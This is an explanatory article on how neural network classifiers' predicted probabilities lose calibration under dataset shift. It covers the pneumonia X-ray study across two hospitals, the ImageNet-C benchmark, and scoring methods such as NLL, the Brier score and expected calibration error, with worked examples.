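# Predictive uncertainty of neural networks under dataset shift, and how deep ensembles fare

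## What reliable uncertainty means when inputs shift

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. Engineers train it by adjusting its parameters, the millions of numbers inside the network, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, the training data. For each input, the network gives a probability for every category. These probabilities are its predictive distribution, and predictive uncertainty is the doubt they express. A doctor can act on that doubt only if the probabilities match how often the predictions are correct, and they often stop matching when the inputs differ from the training data. Researchers call any such difference dataset shift. Since 2015 they have tried many ways of keeping the probabilities reliable under shift, and averaging the predictions of several independently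 trained networks, a deep ensemble, has repeatedly done better than relying on one.

### From raw outputs to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per category, a logit, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that for category *k* out of *K*

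$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where the *z*'s are the logits. Suppose an X-ray produces a logit of 2 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. Softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. Double both logits, to 4 and 0, and pneumonia is still the top answer but its probability is now 0.98. The decision is the same and the stated certainty is quite different, so counting right and wrong decisions will never show which of the two numbers was appropriate.

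A network's confidence is the probability it gives its top answer. With softmax over *K* categories, confidence cannot fall below 1/*K*, because the *K* probabilities must add up to 1. Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, point out that the confidence of a classifier of retinal photographs therefore cannot go below 0.5 with two categories or 0.2 with five. A standard classifier also has no category for "none of these", and the closest it can come is to spread probability evenly over all the categories.

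Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. The usual illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, a network has perfect calibration if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{top answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

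*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) also sets out a stricter version, which covers every probability in the distribution, not just the largest. Most experiments use the version for the top answer. Both versions describe groups of predictions. A single patient either has pneumonia or does not, so one outcome cannot show that a predicted probability of 0.8 was wrong.

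Accuracy, the share of top answers that are correct, is separate from calibration. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an older five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that several of the newest image classifiers were both accurate and well calibrated, so higher accuracy need not come with worse calibration. A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If a third of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, a classifier that answers "no pneumonia" with two-thirds confidence for every scan is perfectly calibrated but never detects a case.

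Calibration helps divide work sensibly between a model and a person. Minderer and colleagues give the example of a medical system that refers low-confidence images to a physician and handles the rest alone. If its confidence is too high, the physician never sees the images that most need a second opinion.

### A pneumonia classifier in another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined how such a classifier performs at a different hospital. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) or from Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested each network on the other institution's scans. Their main score was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen scan without it. The NIH network's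 AUC fell from 0.750 on NIH scans to 0.695 on Mount Sinai scans, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai scans to 0.717 on NIH scans.

Those are moderate losses in the ability to rank patients, but the predicted probabilities degraded much more. A calibration slope is 1 when the observed frequency of disease rises in step with the predicted probability. The slope for the Mount Sinai network at NIH was 0.047, meaning that pneumonia was barely more common when the predicted probability was higher. The slope for the NIH network at Mount Sinai was 10.4.

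Much of this is due to how common the disease was. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH ones. The images also contain traces of their origin. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of scans from these two institutions, helped by details such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The meaning of the label differed too, since the labelling software for Mount Sinai counted a scan as positive when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

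So one move between hospitals combines several shifts. Theorists often study a simpler case, covariate shift, which *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. Slightly blurring photographs comes close to this, but the pneumonia scans don't fit the definition, because the same shadow on a lung is more likely to mean pneumonia in a ward where a third of the patients have it. Real shifts are often mixtures. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers changes in scanner, tissue stain, patient population, geography and disease prevalence, and some of its datasets contain several of these at once.

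### Inputs with a known label and inputs without one

The scans in that experiment were shifted inputs, and each had a correct answer on the classifier's list. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, in the narrow sense, has none. If someone uploads a chest X-ray to a program that grades retinal disease from 0 to 4, for example, no grade is right. Researchers can measure calibration directly on shifted inputs by comparing confidence with accuracy. Accuracy has no meaning for OOD inputs, so they can only check whether confidence drops or the entropy of the predictive distribution rises. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and is highest when all categories are equally likely.

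Papers use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) loosely. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) draw this distinction in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* but call both kinds "OOD inputs" in their formal set-up. Minderer and colleagues call a set of corrupted photographs an out-of-distribution benchmark, although every photograph has a known label.

Accuracy will presumably fall as the shift grows, but Ovadia and colleagues want confidence to fall with it, so that a network that is well calibrated on its original data stays well calibrated. If a scan classifier is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, and at the new hospital it is right only 70% of the time, its average confidence there should be about 70%. Staff could then tell from the lower confidence that the classifier had become less accurate. On fully OOD inputs, the predicted distribution should be close to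 flat.

A drop in confidence is not enough, since it can be too small or too large. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, from October 2026, compares three networks that outline liver tumours on scans. Two of them were overconfident on one collection of scans and underconfident on another. On the scans where these two failed completely, their highest probabilities averaged 0.41 to 0.46, low enough for a simple threshold to send those scans to a radiologist. Where the third network failed completely, its highest probabilities averaged around 0.98, too high for any plausible threshold to flag the scans.

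### Why calibration on familiar data guarantees nothing elsewhere

A natural response is to correct the classifier's probabilities before deployment. Post-hoc calibration does this with held-out data, and its simplest form, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one fitted number. Guo and colleagues, who popularized the method, state that it applies when the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, a 2020 paper, derives mathematical guarantees for calibrated probabilities, but they too require the test data to have the same distribution as the validation data.

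Calibration can change when inputs shift because it is defined as an average over the inputs that arrive. Suppose that, among the scans to which a network assigns a confidence of 0.8, half are easy ones that it gets right 95% of the time and half are hard ones that it gets right 65% of the time. Its accuracy on these scans is 80%, so calibration is perfect. At a hospital where nine in ten of those scans are hard, accuracy on them drops to 68%, even though the network and the correct reading of each scan are unchanged.

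A change in prevalence can damage calibration far more. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated at Mount Sinai and gives a scan an 80% probability of pneumonia. By Bayes' rule, with the two prevalences that Zech and colleagues report, the probability for the same scan at NIH should be about 8.5%. The difference in prevalence is enough to cause this drop, even if sick lungs look the same in both places and healthy lungs do too.

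Recent measurements agree with the arithmetic. Poyrazer and colleagues used 3,662 retinal photographs from an eye hospital in India to train small classifiers on top of three pretrained networks and to fit the temperature. They then applied the classifiers and temperatures unchanged to 1,744 photographs from a hospital in France. The expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was between 0.014 and 0.022 on the Indian photographs and between 0.086 and 0.149 on the French ones. Temperature scaling barely changed the error on the French photographs, lowering it by 0.004 and 0.014 for two of the networks and raising it by 0.002 for the third. For satellite images under simulated cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an error of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, and attributes this to fitting the temperature once on clean images,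 which provide no information about cloud.

Temperature scaling can still help under shift, even without a guarantee. In *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, from May 2026, it improved calibration more on images from outside sources than on internal ones. If a network is overconfident everywhere, softening its probabilities moves them in the right direction everywhere. But nobody can tell from the original site's data alone whether the network will also be overconfident at a new site. Someone who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can reweight the old examples to match the new mix, an approach suggested in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. However, the weights are usually unknown, and estimating them requires at least some unlabelled data from the new site.

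### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A classifier can give a probability of 0.5 for pneumonia for two different reasons. The scan may show a faint shadow that turns out to be pneumonia in half of all such patients, so even a perfect classifier would output 0.5. Or the scan may come from a type of machine that was absent from the training data, so the training data doesn't determine what the output should be. The first case is aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the data itself, and the second is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) write in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that safety requirements have made this distinction important. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) describes aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty about what a random draw from a distribution will be, and epistemic uncertainty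 as uncertainty about which distribution is the relevant one.

The distinction is less firm than the names suggest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. Uncertainty about the faint shadow is irreducible for a classifier that receives one frontal X-ray, but a blood test might resolve it. Machine learning researchers usually use "epistemic" more narrowly. According to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), they mean uncertainty about the network's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce.

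Epistemic uncertainty matters most under dataset shift. A large training set can determine the probabilities for familiar scans but leave them almost arbitrary for unfamiliar ones, and another ten thousand scans from the old hospital may not help. A single network's softmax output merges both kinds of uncertainty into one number. Training several networks gives at least a hint of the difference, because networks that agree where the data determine the answer can still disagree elsewhere.

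### Corrupted images and unrelated datasets

Testing this on hospitals is slow, and each hospital supplies only one shift, of unknown size and with causes that are hard to separate. Much of the research has therefore used artificial shifts of controlled severity. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) is the standard source. It introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of computer-generated corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Each imitates something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves, and frost when ice coats the lens. Each type has five severities, so every image has 75 corrupted versions, all with the original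 label. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks.

Researchers are supposed to train on clean images only. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruption types so that researchers could tune their methods without using the test corruptions. These extras are why the number of types varies between papers. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) lists 19, while Ovadia and colleagues used 16, for 80 combinations of type and severity. The benchmark began as a test of accuracy, and the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues turned it into a large-scale test of calibration.

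*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings on synthetic corruptions do not always hold on realistic shifts, so they used none. The strongest corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves describe as "pulverizing", may also destroy the evidence for an image's label. The label is still correct because it comes from the undamaged photograph, but without that evidence even an ideal classifier would be unsure. Some of the uncertainty a model should show at severity five is therefore aleatoric, and the benchmark cannot separate it from the rest.

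To test networks on OOD inputs, researchers use a second dataset whose categories do not overlap with those of the first. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, they used Not-MNIST, which consists of letters. No house number is a cat or a truck, so any confident answer is a mistake. Such pairs are easy to assemble, but the two datasets look so different that testing on them reveals little about the harder case of an unknown category that resembles the known ones. Ovadia and colleagues came closer to that case with DNA sequences, using ten classes of bacteria for training and 60 other classes as OOD inputs. In their experiment with newsgroup messages, they trained on ten discussion topics and called messages from ten other topics "shifted", although none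 of the ten known labels is correct for those messages, which makes them OOD inputs in the narrow sense.

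## How predicted probabilities are scored

Weather forecasters needed a way to score probabilities long before machine learning researchers did. One day's weather can't show whether a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was right. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that people had argued about how to check weather forecasts for more than half a century, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. Most papers on neural network uncertainty still report the score he proposed, along with two others.

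Scores for predicted probabilities have to distinguish between classifiers that are equally accurate but assign different probabilities. Suppose 60% of the scans in a test set show pneumonia. One classifier gives every scan a 90% probability of pneumonia, and another gives every scan 60%. Both always answer "pneumonia", so both are right 60% of the time.

### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

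Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. For *N* inputs, with *y<sub>n</sub>* the correct answer for input *x<sub>n</sub>*,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

Negative log-likelihood uses the natural logarithm, and lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of the scans show pneumonia. A classifier that gives every scan a 90% chance of pneumonia scores 0.105 on each scan with pneumonia and 2.303 on each scan without it, for an average of 0.98. A classifier that gives every scan a 60% chance averages 0.67.

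The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for the correct category and 0 for every other:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(p_{nk} - y_{nk}\right)^2$$

The 90% classifier's Brier score is 0.02 when it is right and 1.62 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.66. The 60% classifier averages 0.48. Ovadia and colleagues also divide by the number of categories, which would turn these averages into 0.33 and 0.24. On ImageNet, dividing by the 1,000 categories makes every Brier score a thousand times smaller, so scores from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same formula.

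The 60% classifier does better on both scores, but the two scores can rank classifiers differently. NLL has no upper limit, while the Brier score cannot exceed 2. For example, a cautious classifier might give the correct answer a probability of 80% in all of 100 cases, while a bold one gives it 99% in 99 cases and one in a trillion in the last. The bold classifier has the better Brier score (0.02 against 0.08), but that last case gives it the worse NLL (0.29 against 0.22). Ovadia and colleagues list this sensitivity to very small probabilities as a drawback of NLL. They criticize the Brier score for roughly the opposite reason. If a patient has a rare disease, a classifier that gave it a probability of one in a thousand gets almost the same Brier score as one that gave it one in ten thousand, although the probabilities differ tenfold.

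Unlike NLL, the Brier score also depends on how a classifier spreads probability among the wrong categories. If there are three categories and the correct one gets 0.6, the Brier score is 0.32 when the remaining 0.4 goes to one wrong category and 0.24 when it is split evenly between the two, while NLL is 0.51 in both cases.

### Why honest probabilities get the best score

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report published as a journal article in 2007. They write scores as rewards, so their signs are the opposite of the ones here.

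For two categories the proof takes one line. Let *q* be the true probability of pneumonia and *p* the stated one. The expected Brier score is

$$q \cdot 2(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\cdot 2p^2 = 2(p-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)$$

The forecaster cannot control the last term. The term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, and for the 90% classifier it is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, the difference between 0.66 and 0.48.

NLL works the same way. Its expected value is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = *q*. The penalty for any other report is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

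$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

In the example this comes to 0.31, the gap between the two NLLs.

Some plausible scores fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's reward is the probability she gave to the correct answer. If the true probability of an event is 0.6 and she reports *p*, her expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1. Gneiting and Raftery show that this linear score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since reporting the true 60% maximizes expected accuracy, but so does reporting 90%.

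Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of proper scoring rules to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed these rules during the 1970s into a principled way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

Which proper rule to use depends on the decisions that follow. Suppose a doctor treats whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds some threshold, which is low if a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary treatment. Schervish showed that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of the losses at all possible thresholds, a result Gneiting and Raftery restate. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. NLL gives a threshold *t* a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much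 as one of 50%. NLL's heavy penalty for confident mistakes is therefore reasonable when such mistakes would be disastrous, but unhelpful when most decisions have thresholds near 50%.

Engineers usually train classifiers by minimizing NLL on the training data, but the resulting classifiers are often badly calibrated. Minderer and colleagues explain that a proper score guarantees calibration only at its minimum and with unlimited data. Wang (2023) explains in *Calibration in Deep Learning* that, when data is limited and a large network already classifies its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce NLL on those examples by pushing the probabilities it assigns to the correct classes towards 1. NLL on new examples then starts to rise, and the network becomes overconfident.

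### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A single proper score mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. The Brier score splits neatly into these components. Put inputs that received the same prediction into one group, and write *p<sub>gk</sub>* for the probability that group *g* received for category *k*, *f<sub>gk</sub>* for how often category *k* was correct in that group, and *f<sub>k</sub>* for how often it was correct overall. Then

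$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k f_k(1-f_k)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\sum_k (f_{gk}-f_k)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\sum_k (p_{gk}-f_{gk})^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the labels in the test set. Resolution grows as the classifier separates inputs into groups with different outcomes. Reliability is the calibration error, so a lower value is better despite the name.

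The table adds a third classifier to the example. This classifier gives half of the scans a 90% probability of pneumonia and the other half 30%, and pneumonia occurs at those rates in the two halves.

| Stated probability of pneumonia | Accuracy | NLL | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 60% | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
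| Always 60% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 90% or 30%, by scan | 80% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The classifier that always predicts 60% is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives easy and hard cases the same probability. The classifier that sorts the scans has the same reliability and ECE but much better NLL and Brier scores.

Ovadia and colleagues credit DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with the split into calibration and refinement for classification, and Bröcker (2009) with extending it to every proper scoring rule. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) also cites a 1973 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy.

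The uncertainty term can change under dataset shift. With the prevalences from the two-hospital pneumonia study, it is 0.45 at Mount Sinai and 0.024 at the NIH, where pneumonia was much rarer. A classifier that always predicted the local prevalence would get those two numbers as its Brier scores, so it would appear much better at the NIH without being any better at identifying pneumonia. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such comparisons confuse how good a forecaster is with how predictable the events are. Brier scores can be used to compare two methods on the same shifted images, but one method's scores before and after a shift are much harder to interpret, because the shift may have changed the difficulty of the task.

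### Expected calibration error

Many researchers therefore also want a number for calibration alone. Naeini and colleagues proposed the expected calibration error (ECE) in 2015. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that the original proposal left two things open: how to choose the bins, and what to do with more than two categories. Most later papers follow the choices that Guo and colleagues made in 2017. They sort predictions by confidence, the probability of the top answer, into bins of equal width between 0 and 1, usually 15 of them. Then

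$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of predictions in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is the share of them that are correct and conf(*b*) is their average confidence. The 90% classifier fills a single bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so its ECE is 0.30.

Ovadia and colleagues print a different definition of ECE, apparently by mistake, that bins predictions by the probability of the true label. Under that definition, the perfectly calibrated 60% classifier would have an ECE of 0.48, because its correct answers would fall in one bin with an accuracy of 1 and its errors in another with an accuracy of 0. They report low ECE for several methods on unshifted data, which would hardly be possible if they had computed it that way.

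A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated. Points below it are overconfident, because confidence exceeds accuracy, and points above it are underconfident. Wang's survey reverses these two labels. The diagram shows whether each gap reflects too much confidence or too little, which ECE does not because it uses absolute gaps. The maximum calibration error, a related metric, is the largest gap in any bin. It suits applications where severe miscalibration in even one range of probabilities is dangerous.

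ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Ovadia and colleagues give the usual reason: a classifier can get a perfect ECE by predicting the overall frequencies for every input, as the 60% classifier does. On a finite test set, reporting the true probabilities can even make the score worse. Suppose the classifier that sorts scans into 90% and 30% is tested on 100 of them, 50 of each kind. In each half, the observed frequency will differ from the predicted probability by a few points by chance, and because ECE adds up absolute gaps, these errors cannot cancel. Its expected ECE is about 0.04. If it instead reported 80% confidence in every top answer, the average of its 90% and 70% confidences, its predictions would be less informative, but all 100 scans would share a bin, some of the errors would cancel, and the expected ECE would improve to about 0.03.

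### How bins and sample size distort ECE

That example used two bins and a true calibration error of zero. Real measurements face two distortions, which push in opposite directions.

Errors within a bin can cancel, which makes ECE too low. Suppose half of the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 80% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though the confidence in each half is off by 0.08. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error. They also construct a case in which the true error is at least 0.49 and the binned error is 0.

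They then tested for the effect on ImageNet. They recalibrated an image classifier on 20,000 photographs, used 5,000 more to choose bins with equal numbers of predictions, and measured the calibration error on another 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. When a paper reports an ECE close to zero after recalibration, the low value may be partly due to coarse bins.

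With limited data, chance has the opposite effect and raises ECE. Even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, the accuracy in a bin almost never equals its average confidence, and every deviation counts as error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences resembled those of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. With 200 predictions and the usual 15 bins, ECE was consistently substantial even though the true calibration error was zero. They found this bias to be worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for the best-calibrated methods.

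In their simulations, researchers needed over 10,000 predictions to detect a miscalibration of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Medical test sets are often that small. By this standard, the small errors that Poyrazer and colleagues measured on Indian retinal photographs are hard to distinguish from perfect calibration, but the largest errors on the French photographs are too big to dismiss for this reason.

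The bias also depends on accuracy, which matters for any study of shift. The accuracy of a bin fluctuates most when it is near 50% and least when it is near 0 or 100%, so ECE is biased upward more for less accurate models. Minderer and colleagues show that, because of this bias, the number of bins can determine whether more accurate models appear better or worse calibrated. Across image classifiers from one family, ECE after temperature scaling rose with classification error for some numbers of bins and fell with it for others.

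The same bias explains only a small part of the rise in ECE that researchers see on the standard benchmarks as images become more corrupted. With 10,000 test images in ten bins of equal size, chance alone adds roughly 0.005 to ECE at 95% accuracy and 0.012 at 60%, which is far too little to explain a rise of 0.1. On a few hundred scans from a new hospital, however, the bias could account for a large part of the apparent deterioration.

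### Better estimates of calibration error

Neural networks give most inputs a confidence close to 1, so with equal-width bins, one or two bins at the top hold nearly all the predictions and the rest are almost empty. The easiest fix is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. Nixon and colleagues found that with equal-mass bins, the ranking of recalibration methods was more stable when they varied the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues later found that equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for all three binning estimators they tested.

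Another repair is to subtract the error that chance would produce. Meteorologists worked out such a correction for the squared calibration error, and Kumar and colleagues brought it into machine learning:

$$\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\left[\bigl(\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(b)\,\bigl(1-\text{acc}(b)\bigr)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

The subtracted fraction estimates the variance in the bin's accuracy due to chance. For 100 predictions with an accuracy of 60%, it is 0.0024, the square of a gap of about five percentage points. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that outputs only *B* different probabilities, the number of test cases required for a good estimate grows with the square root of *B* when this correction is used, and in proportion to *B* without it.

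Roelofs and colleagues proposed a third approach, which sets the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. To test whether the choice of estimator affects practical decisions, they used different estimators to choose a recalibration method for each of ten image classifiers. Their estimator led to the same choice as their best reconstruction of the true calibration curve for seven classifiers, and standard ECE did so for three. In their simulations, their estimator did better than the meteorologists' correction on miscalibrated models but worse on perfectly calibrated ones, and both did better than the standard practice.

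The automatic method assumes that higher confidence means higher accuracy, but Roelofs and colleagues exclude shifts between datasets when they justify this assumption. It can come close to failing at a new hospital, as it did for the Mount Sinai network at the NIH. The correction by subtraction does not need this assumption, so it seems safer there.

None of this helps with the probabilities that ECE leaves out. Kumar and colleagues imagine a system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else. The 10% matters a great deal to the doctor, but ECE uses only the 50%. Nixon and colleagues proposed two measures that cover every category. Static calibration error calculates the binned gap separately for each category and averages the results. Adaptive calibration error does the same with equal-mass bins. *Enhancing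 Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still defines both in the same form, although most papers lead with plain ECE.

### When two scores rank the same models differently

The choice of score matters because different scores can rank the same models differently. Nixon and colleagues ranked ten models per dataset by many variants of calibration error and measured how well the rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average agreement was between 0.43 and 0.62 for CIFAR-10, depending on the variant, and between 0.11 and 0.35 for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

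An ImageNet experiment by Nixon and colleagues shows that the best way to correct predicted probabilities can depend on how calibration error is measured. They used histogram binning, which replaces a predicted probability with the frequency observed for similar predictions in held-out data. Binning all categories together reduced the classifier's ECE, which also pools categories, from 0.067 to 0.015, but it reduced the error calculated separately for each category only from 0.224 to 0.181. Binning each category separately raised ECE to 0.083 but reduced the per-category error to 0.156, the lowest of any option they tested.

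ECE and the Brier score can disagree for a more basic reason. Suppose the sorting classifier's predictions were slightly too extreme, at 95% and 20% instead of the correct 90% and 30% in the table. Its ECE would be 0.075 and its Brier score 0.31. ECE would rank it below the classifier that predicts 60% for every case, while the Brier score would rank it far above.

For most purposes, the Brier score is more useful than ECE because it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two image classifiers of different sizes. One had a classification error 0.08 lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. They assumed a user could reject low-confidence predictions at a fixed cost, for example by asking a physician. The more accurate classifier cost less to use unless the user rejected over 70% of the images. They add that real costs are complex and could give a different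 result.

Proper scores have the opposite weakness, because a new method can achieve a better Brier score by being more accurate while its calibration stays the same or gets worse. Across the models that Minderer and colleagues tested, NLL and the Brier score both followed classification error closely, so the researchers calculated how much better or worse each model's score was than its accuracy would predict. If a paper reports only NLL or only ECE, readers can't tell whether accuracy or calibration improved. A fair comparison may also require temperature scaling every method first, particularly when ensembles are involved.

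### Scoring against the judgments of many people

All of these scores assume that each input has one correct label. People sometimes disagree about the label, and researchers have recently asked whether a classifier's probabilities should match that disagreement. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), a preprint from July, uses two datasets that record the disagreement. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments per example on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

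When the target is a distribution of human labels *q*, the Brier score for one input is the squared distance between *p* and *q*. The unavoidable term 2*q*(1 − *q*) from the earlier formula drops out, so a classifier that matches the human distribution exactly scores 0. If 60 of 100 radiologists saw pneumonia in a scan, the 90% classifier would score 0.18 and the 60% classifier would score 0.

Dogah fitted the temperature of each classifier twice, once on ordinary single labels and once on half of the human label distributions, then compared the two on the other half. The temperature from single labels gave a worse Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for sentences. The other temperature was almost certain to do better because Dogah tuned it for this score on the same kind of data, so the sizes of the differences are more informative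 than their signs. The largest difference, 0.134, comes from a set of sentences on which the models were right only about half the time.

On one set of sentences, the ranking of temperatures for DistilBERT, a small language model, also reversed depending on whether the target was the majority answer or the full range of human answers. The temperature from single labels gave the better ECE against the majority answer (0.091 versus 0.130) but the worse Brier score against the full range (0.184 versus 0.140).

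Matching human disagreement is not always the right goal. If annotators cannot tell whether a tiny blurred photograph shows a cat or a dog, a classifier that can tell should not lower its confidence to match theirs, because the animal was one or the other. For the sentences in ChaosNLI, there may be no correct answer beyond what competent readers think. The dataset also concentrates on ambiguous examples, so the 0.079 probably overstates the problem for ordinary text. Dogah's models have at most 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and he makes no claim about larger ones.

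### Measures for inputs with no correct label

NLL, the Brier score and ECE all need a correct label. OOD inputs that belong to none of the training classes, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, have no correct label, so researchers look only at the predictions.

One way is to plot histograms of entropy, which for a single prediction is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one category has all the probability and log *K* when the probability is evenly spread, which for ten categories is 2.30. Ovadia and colleagues plot it for familiar inputs and for OOD inputs. A good classifier has low entropy on most of the familiar inputs and close to the maximum on the OOD inputs. The comparison needs both, because a classifier that gave every category 10% for every input would look ideal on the OOD inputs alone. Histograms of confidence serve the same purpose.

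A plot of accuracy against confidence more closely reflects how people would use a classifier. For each of a range of confidence thresholds, the researcher discards the predictions below it and calculates the accuracy of the rest. If the test set includes OOD inputs, every prediction on them counts as an error, so a classifier that is confident about OOD images of house numbers will have poor accuracy even at high thresholds. The curve can make a classifier that is almost never confident look better than it is, because its accuracy above 90% confidence may come from a few easy images. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also plot how many predictions remain above each threshold.

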